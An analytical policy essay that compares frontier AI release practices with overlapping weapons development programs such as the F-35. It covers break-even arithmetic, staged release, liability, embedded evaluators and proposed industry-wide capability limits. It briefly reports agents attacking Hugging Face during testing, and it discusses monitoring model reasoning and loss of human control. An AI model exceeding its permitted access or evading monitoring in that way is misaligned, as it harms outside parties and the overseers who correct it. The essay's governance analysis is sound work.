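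Pachocki considers defense the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Attackers will soon have powerful AI, so defenders need it to secure computer systems first, and he thinks they have little time to do so. This is a serious argument for developing such models but a weaker one for releasing them to everyone. A developer can give a model to people who protect hospitals and power grids before releasing it to the public, although some attackers may still get it.

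The leaders of the main American companies have also become more willing to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), now argues that developers must slow the growth of their models' abilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He still warns that a decision not to build AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, and believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

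Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably to Amodei's proposal. These companies compete with one another, so each would risk much less by waiting if they all slowed down. However, welcoming a proposal doesn't commit a company to following it, and none of these executives can speak for developers in China. Karpf also questions whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it.

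The danger from rivals is therefore a better argument for common rules than for early release. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists the principles that Amodei has since proposed for legislation, including testing, auditing, and a speed limit to keep AI from taking over the work of improving itself. A legal requirement would remove much of a developer's disadvantage, at least against competitors under the same law. Until such a law exists, a developer that believes its rivals are reckless has a real reason not to wait long.

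### A break-even comparison

The arguments for and against overlap fit into one comparison. Releasing a model before its requirements are finished is worthwhile if

U + V > R + H

U is the benefit of earlier use, and V is the value of what the developer learns from that use. R is the expected extra cost of retrofitting safeguards, and H is the expected harm from releasing early instead of waiting.

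Suppose that a company could release a model now or spend six months finishing its safety requirements first. All the numbers are invented:

- Early release would bring the company $300 million in profit and its customers another $300 million in benefits.
- The company would learn things worth $100 million to it.
- There is a 40 percent chance that it would later need a retrofit costing $500 million, so R is $200 million.
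- There is a 10 percent chance that the model has a dangerous flaw, which would do $200 million of harm a month. Waiting would remove the flaw.
- The company would bear 5 percent of that harm, through lawsuits and lost sales.

In one case, the company finds the flaw after three months and the harm stops. In the other, attackers have used the model to obtain something they can keep, such as a new weapon, so the harm continues for 36 months whatever the company does.

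| In millions of dollars | Everyone, harm stops | Everyone, harm continues | Company, harm stops | Company, harm continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier use | +600 | +600 | +300 | +300 |
| Learning | +100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Expected retrofit | −200 | −200 | −200 | −200 |
| Expected harm | −60 | −720 | −3 | −36 |
| Result | +440 | −220 | +197 | +164 |

Early release is clearly worthwhile for society as a whole if the harm stops when the company fixes the model, but it is a mistake if the harm continues after the fix. The company makes money in both cases, so it releases the model early either way.

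The chance of a serious flaw at which early release stops making sense also depends heavily on whether the harm stops. If it does, early release makes sense for everyone together until that chance reaches 83 percent. If the harm continues, the limit is about 7 percent for everyone together and 56 percent for the company alone. Tests as uncertain as the laboratory biology trial can't distinguish a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw from a 10 percent chance, so when harm can't be undone, a developer may have no way of knowing whether the risk is above or below the 7 percent limit.

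The example assumes that six more months would remove the flaw, which favors waiting. If the delay only halved the chance of the flaw, early release would add $360 million of expected harm instead of $720 million, and everyone together would gain $140 million from releasing early. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, stresses that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people train, test and examine their models. A delay is worth paying for only to the extent that developers use it to do these things better.

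In weapons programs, the same government usually pays for the early aircraft and the repairs, and suffers any loss of military strength. The people who decide still don't bear all the consequences. Glass notes that managers may favor concurrency so that they are still in their jobs when the weapon arrives, and contractors may favor it because the government commits production money sooner. But Congress can at least weigh the benefits and costs in the same budget. By contrast, Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents, and neither did the organizations whose email Russian hackers stole have a say in Anthropic's release dates.

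A company can also be too cautious, because it ignores most of the benefit to its customers as well as most of the harm to outsiders. If it earned only $50 million of the $600 million from earlier use, it would wait even in the case where the harm stops, and everyone together would lose $440 million. With the original numbers and lasting harm, waiting would become more profitable only once the company bore about 28 percent of the damage, instead of 5 percent.

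## Ways to limit the cost of overlap

In the break-even example, the company bore only 5 percent of the harm, so it released its model early even when doing so was a net loss for everyone combined. Weapons auditors have recommended ways to stop managers from committing too early for decades, and AI developers have adopted rough versions of several. Most of these work only if someone is able and willing to stop a program that is already spending money.

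### Evidence before commitment

GAO's main remedy is to set decision points where a program must show what it has learned before it gets money for the next step. Managers must show that the technologies are mature before they start designing the product, and that the design passes its tests before they start production. If testers find a flaw before the second decision point, N in the retrofit formula is zero.

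The F-35 program passed both points without the evidence. GAO advised the Pentagon in 2001 to wait until the critical technologies were mature, and in 2006 to delay production because the program had done less than 1 percent of its testing. Both times the Pentagon judged the risk acceptable and carried on. According to GAO, Congress then imposed some of the delay by cutting $561 million from the 2007 budget request, which reduced that year's order from five aircraft to two.

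A program can undermine a decision point by placing it too late. In 2015 the Missile Defense Agency promised not to field a new type of interceptor, the CE-II Block I, until one had hit a target in a test. Mostly Missile Defense (2015) pointed out that the promise applied only to the last step, lowering the interceptors into their silos. The agency had already bought the interceptors and would be well into assembling them by the time of the test, so a failed test could still have meant retrofitting them.

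Managers can also cut the tests meant to supply the evidence. In 2008 the F-35 program raised its financial reserve from about $400 million to about $1 billion by reducing its test resources. GAO objected, but the Pentagon kept the plan. The reserve ran out again. In 2010, according to GAO, the Pentagon restored one of the two test aircraft it had dropped and assigned three production aircraft to help with testing.

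The closest AI counterpart to GAO's idea is a capability threshold that calls for safeguards before a company trains or releases a model. Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025 show that this can work when the company has prepared. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for frontier reinforcement learning is even closer, because it would require safety documentation before a run continues. OpenAI writes that this documentation would ideally be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. It calls this an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behavior that is hard to predict.

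An AI developer could evade such a rule much as the Missile Defense Agency did. If it reserves the computers, promises customers a launch date and only then writes the safety case, the reviewers will know how much a refusal would cost.

Anthropic has adopted a simpler rule based on time. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Amodei's promise that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. A fixed delay is easier to check than an argument about risk. But the rule requires no evidence, so Anthropic may use the model for this research on day 15 even if its researchers have learned nothing reassuring. Amodei admits that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 days or more he discusses in the same essay.

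### How often the Pentagon followed GAO's advice

GAO publishes the status of its recommendations. The table covers eight in which GAO asked the Pentagon to delay a commitment until it had better evidence.

| Year | Advice | Pentagon's reply | What happened | GAO's status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Test each F-35 version's basic airframe before investing in production | Partly agreed | Congress cut the first orders; the Pentagon later cut planned purchases during testing by about 35% | Implemented |
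| 2006 | Then keep orders small until a complete F-35 passes flight tests | Partly agreed | The same | Implemented |
| 2007 | Buy no more than 24 F-35s a year until each version shows its basic flying qualities | Refused | The Pentagon cut 122 aircraft from five years of orders in 2010, but bought 30 that year | Implemented |
| 2012 | Hit a target with a CE-II interceptor before restarting production | Agreed | The agency restarted after the hit of June 2014 | Implemented |
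| 2012 | Complete three SM-3 Block IB tests before buying more than testing needs | Agreed | The agency got permission to buy components before the third test | Not implemented |
| 2012 | Finish a design review of the SM-3 Block IIB before committing to develop it | Agreed | The Pentagon cancelled the program first | Not implemented |
| 2015 | Hit a target with a CE-II Block I before producing it for use | Partly agreed | The agency did not wait | Not implemented |
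| 2017 | Finish testing the F-35 before requesting proposals for Block 4 | Refused | The program delayed its Block 4 contracts by a year | Implemented |

By GAO's count, the Pentagon implemented five of the eight recommendations. It agreed to wait for the evidence and then did so in only one case, the CE-II, and by then two tests had already failed. In the other four cases, GAO gave credit because Congress cut the money or the Pentagon later slowed the program, usually after costs and delays had grown. The label "implemented" therefore reflects the outcome more than whether the Pentagon took the advice.

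Waiting for the CE-II also had drawbacks. Production stopped for about four years. GAO had suggested using the break to upgrade older interceptors, but according to GAO's follow-up, the agency was busy with the test failures and postponed the full upgrades until after 2018.

These eight are not a random sample of GAO's advice. GAO lists three of the seven recommendations in its 2012 missile defense report as implemented. One of the three was for a review of concurrency throughout the Missile Defense Agency. The board that did the review concluded that the agency's tests and reviews had balanced the risk. GAO had also asked the Pentagon to find out whether the President's delivery dates were causing the overlap, but the board did not assess this.

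The Pentagon sometimes adopts an idea years after rejecting it. In 2016 it refused to manage the F-35's modernization as a separate program with its own goals. GAO reported in a 2025 audit that the Pentagon was setting up something similar by September of that year. GAO still lists all six recommendations from that audit as open.

The record gives little reason to rely on an organization to stop itself, even when an auditor publicly tells it to. Congress could at least cut the Pentagon's budget. No legislature has that control over an AI developer, so a threshold in a company's own policy depends even more on the company's restraint.

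### Small lots and staged release

Small production lots limit N directly. The program can keep its workforce and learn to build the product while testing continues, and a problem discovered late affects only a few units.

How well such a limit works depends on what evidence is required to lift it. GAO proposed a cap of 24 F-35s a year until each version had shown its basic flying qualities, which it expected by the end of 2010. At that point, the program had completed only about a tenth of its test points and had barely begun to find the cracks and other faults that it later had to repair. A cap lasting until testing ended would have prevented far more retrofits, but it would also have kept the price per aircraft high for longer.

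Managers can also expand a small production run while still calling it small. The F-35 was still officially in low-rate production when GAO warned, according to Flying magazine, that the Pentagon planned to buy up to 152 aircraft a year.

AI developers get a similar benefit by releasing a model in stages. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities and planned to extend access to more defenders. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* applies the same idea to the whole life of a model. OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them, and adds protection against large-scale misuse when outsiders use them.

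A staged AI release costs less than a small lot of aircraft, because the developer has no factory to keep busy and can widen access in a day. That speed also makes it easier to widen access too soon. If the developer moves to the next stage on an announced date instead of after a specified result, the early stages reduce harm only if a problem happens to appear before that date.

The first stage of a staged release can also be dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before the model had any customers. Publishing a model's weights immediately ends any staged release.

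### Making the developer pay for repairs

A maker that pays for its own mistakes has more reason to find them early. Let x be the cost of extra testing that would catch a flaw before production, p the chance that the flaw exists, R the cost of repairing it later, and s the maker's share of that repair. The maker will pay for the testing itself if

s × p × R > x

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the testing costs $40 million and there is a 50 percent chance of a flaw that would cost $100 million to repair. The testing is worth doing because it saves an average of $50 million in repairs. But a maker that pays half of the repair bill saves an average of only $25 million, so it skips the test. The maker would test only if it had to pay more than 80 percent of the bill.

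Lockheed's share was half under the contracts for F-35 lots five to eight. Earlier contracts had put more of the risk on the government. In 2009 GAO warned that the Pentagon planned to buy hundreds of F-35s on cost-reimbursement contracts, under which the buyer covers the maker's costs even if they exceed the estimate. The Pentagon told Congress in June 2010 that it would use fixed-price contracts from that November, and GAO marked its advice as implemented.

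Such terms don't make the repairs free for the buyer. A maker that expects to pay for retrofits will try to raise its price to cover them, and it can argue that a change is a new requirement that the customer must pay for. Fincantieri and the Navy had that kind of dispute over the Constellation. A buyer can also soften the terms later, as the Pentagon did with the F-35's on-time fees. In February 2026, the Pentagon said it would finish reviewing those fees by September.

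No single buyer can write such a contract for everyone an AI developer's models might harm. Courts can partly substitute for one by making the developer pay for damage afterward. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Altman were defendants in several lawsuits alleging negligence, wrongful death and other product liability claims. Such suits give the company a reason to address harms to individual users, whose families can identify the product and perhaps produce the conversations as evidence.

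Liability is weakest for the largest harms. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so even if courts always find it responsible, its own expected loss is at most $100 million, a tenth of the expected harm. In practice its expected loss may be much smaller, because victims of a computer attack may never learn which model the attacker used.

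Compulsory insurance could raise the amount available to victims, and insurers might charge developers with better safeguards less. But insurers set prices from past claims, and nobody has a useful record of claims for AI-assisted pandemics. An insurer would also probably cap its payment well below the possible damage, so victims might still not be fully compensated.

### Outside testers

In 1983 Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's first testing office independent of the people who wanted a weapon to succeed. It reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. POGO found DOT&E's reporting on the F-35 more candid than any other Pentagon report, and notes that the F-35 program office quickly disputed the findings.

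DOT&E can publish an unwelcome result, but the F-35 program kept buying aircraft while DOT&E was still warning about them. An independent tester prevents managers from hiding a fault but does much less to stop them from knowingly going ahead despite it.

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners who have desks in the banks they examine. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describe the terms.

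| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organization |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto a report | Each organization publishes independently |
| The company's rights | May require narrow redactions | May redact confidential information and request delays |

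This is a large improvement on the earlier arrangement, when evaluators shared a capped connection for a few days. People inside a company can see tests it chose not to publish and models it has not released. They can also start before a model is finished, which gives them a better chance of reporting before a decision.

The right to redact can still keep the most important evidence from the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and METR's staff did see the evidence, but readers have to trust their judgment because they can't check it.

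Delays could do as much damage as redactions. If a company plans to release a model in three weeks and asks an evaluator to hold a critical report for four weeks, the public will learn of the problem only after the release. A narrow scope could also keep evaluators away from the work that matters most.

DOT&E also has the advantage of being established by law. Amodei describes Anthropic's commitment as voluntary and unilateral, and proposes making embedded evaluators one of five principles for federal legislation. He notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. Until a law requires embedded evaluators, a company that dislikes their reports has less reason to renew the arrangement.

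### Who may approve a change

A weapons program's baseline, which sets its original cost, schedule and performance goals, is useful only if the program's managers can't rewrite it when they fall behind. For most major programs, senior Pentagon officials above the program must approve the baseline and any changes to it.

The Missile Defense Agency shows what happens without this control. GAO said in 2013 that the Secretary of Defense had exempted the agency from the usual process in 2002 so it could meet the President's 2004 deadline. The agency first reported baselines for its programs in 2010. By 2013 they were clearer, but GAO still found them useless for judging progress because they left out the military services' costs of operating and supporting the weapons, and because the agency kept changing them. GAO recommended that the agency stabilize them.

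AI developers have parts of such a system. Anthropic publishes its changelog and periodic risk reports, and consults its Long-Term Benefit Trust on changes to its policy. At OpenAI, the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel are among the leaders who can propose updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, according to BlockPort's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI formally reviews the framework at least once a year.

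In both companies, the people with the final say on loosening a requirement work for or govern the company it binds. A developer could reduce this conflict of interest by requiring outside approval to loosen a requirement, while letting its own staff tighten requirements or correct errors without it. For a year after a change, it could also report each result under both the old and new definitions. Neither step would prevent a company from changing its practices without revising the document, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it announced new rules in blog posts.

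Risk reports can partly fill that gap because they describe what a company is doing as well as what it has promised. They also need an outside check. METR said in November that Anthropic's August report had understated how much the company's research was accelerating.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that all frontier developers accept common limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that people need to keep building smarter AI but also limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to them.

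The first of the post's two principles is that developers should agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI becomes, and relax those limits as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The second is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each successive threshold. In Reece's quotation from the post, Altman and Brockman worry that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

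The second principle applies GAO's decision point to a whole industry. It would also help with the competitive problem, since a developer that paused at a threshold would know its rivals had to pause there too. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does. If developers enforced that threshold, they would have a financial reason, which they now lack, to keep their models' reasoning readable.

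OpenAI suggests locating the thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would score 1. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published scores have fallen over time, with GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and the latest models below 0.8. Perplexity in the usual sense can't go below 1, so these scores must use a related scale, which other companies would also have to adopt.

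Developers would also have to agree on which text to test their models on. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) measured how well its models predict the company's own code, which its rivals don't have. If OpenAI shared the code, a rival could train on it and get a better score without building a more capable model, or choose training data that kept its score deceptively poor. A neutral body could keep a secret set of texts and test everyone's models on it. Even then, perplexity describes the base model, and further training could make one of two models with identical scores much better at hacking.

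Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post gives no number for the first limit, no way to check compliance and no consequence for breaking the rules. It also leaves open what evidence would show that people can monitor a model well enough, and who could order a pause if the evidence fell short. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes its present effect, because no model can exceed a limit that has no number. But a later draft could supply the number, and requiring companies to show adequate safeguards first would be demanding if somebody outside the companies judged those safeguards.

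An agreement would also have to make cheating unprofitable. If G is what a company would gain by secretly passing a limit, d the chance that others detect it, and F the penalty, the company has a financial reason to comply only if

d × F > G

If a company stood to gain $1 billion by cheating and had a 25 percent chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $4 billion to deter it. Embedding evaluators at every developer might raise the chance of detection to 80 percent, which would lower that threshold to $1.25 billion. There is no obvious way to collect either sum under a voluntary agreement.

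Companies have struggled to produce even a draft. Altman raised the idea of a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that he later took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and stresses how difficult it would be to get all the developers to agree. If an agreement left out one capable developer, the others would still fear falling behind. Rivals that jointly hold back products may also need assurance that they are not breaking competition law.

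OpenAI accepts that promises are not enough, and in a separate policy statement it asks Congress for mandatory national requirements, including common testing and independent assessment. It also says developers should prioritize safety bars over growth in capabilities if they can't have both. But American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomes the White House's steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is useful after an accident, but it wouldn't show whether either country's developers had stayed below a limit.

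*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei published his own proposals on the same day as OpenAI's post, in an essay that also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic. Reece sees the main difference as between how fast AI advances and how much smarter than people it should become. Rivals could probably agree on a rule about speed sooner, because they wouldn't have to settle how to measure intelligence or how much of it is too much. An evaluator with access to a company's records can check whether it used a new model for research during the first 14 days.
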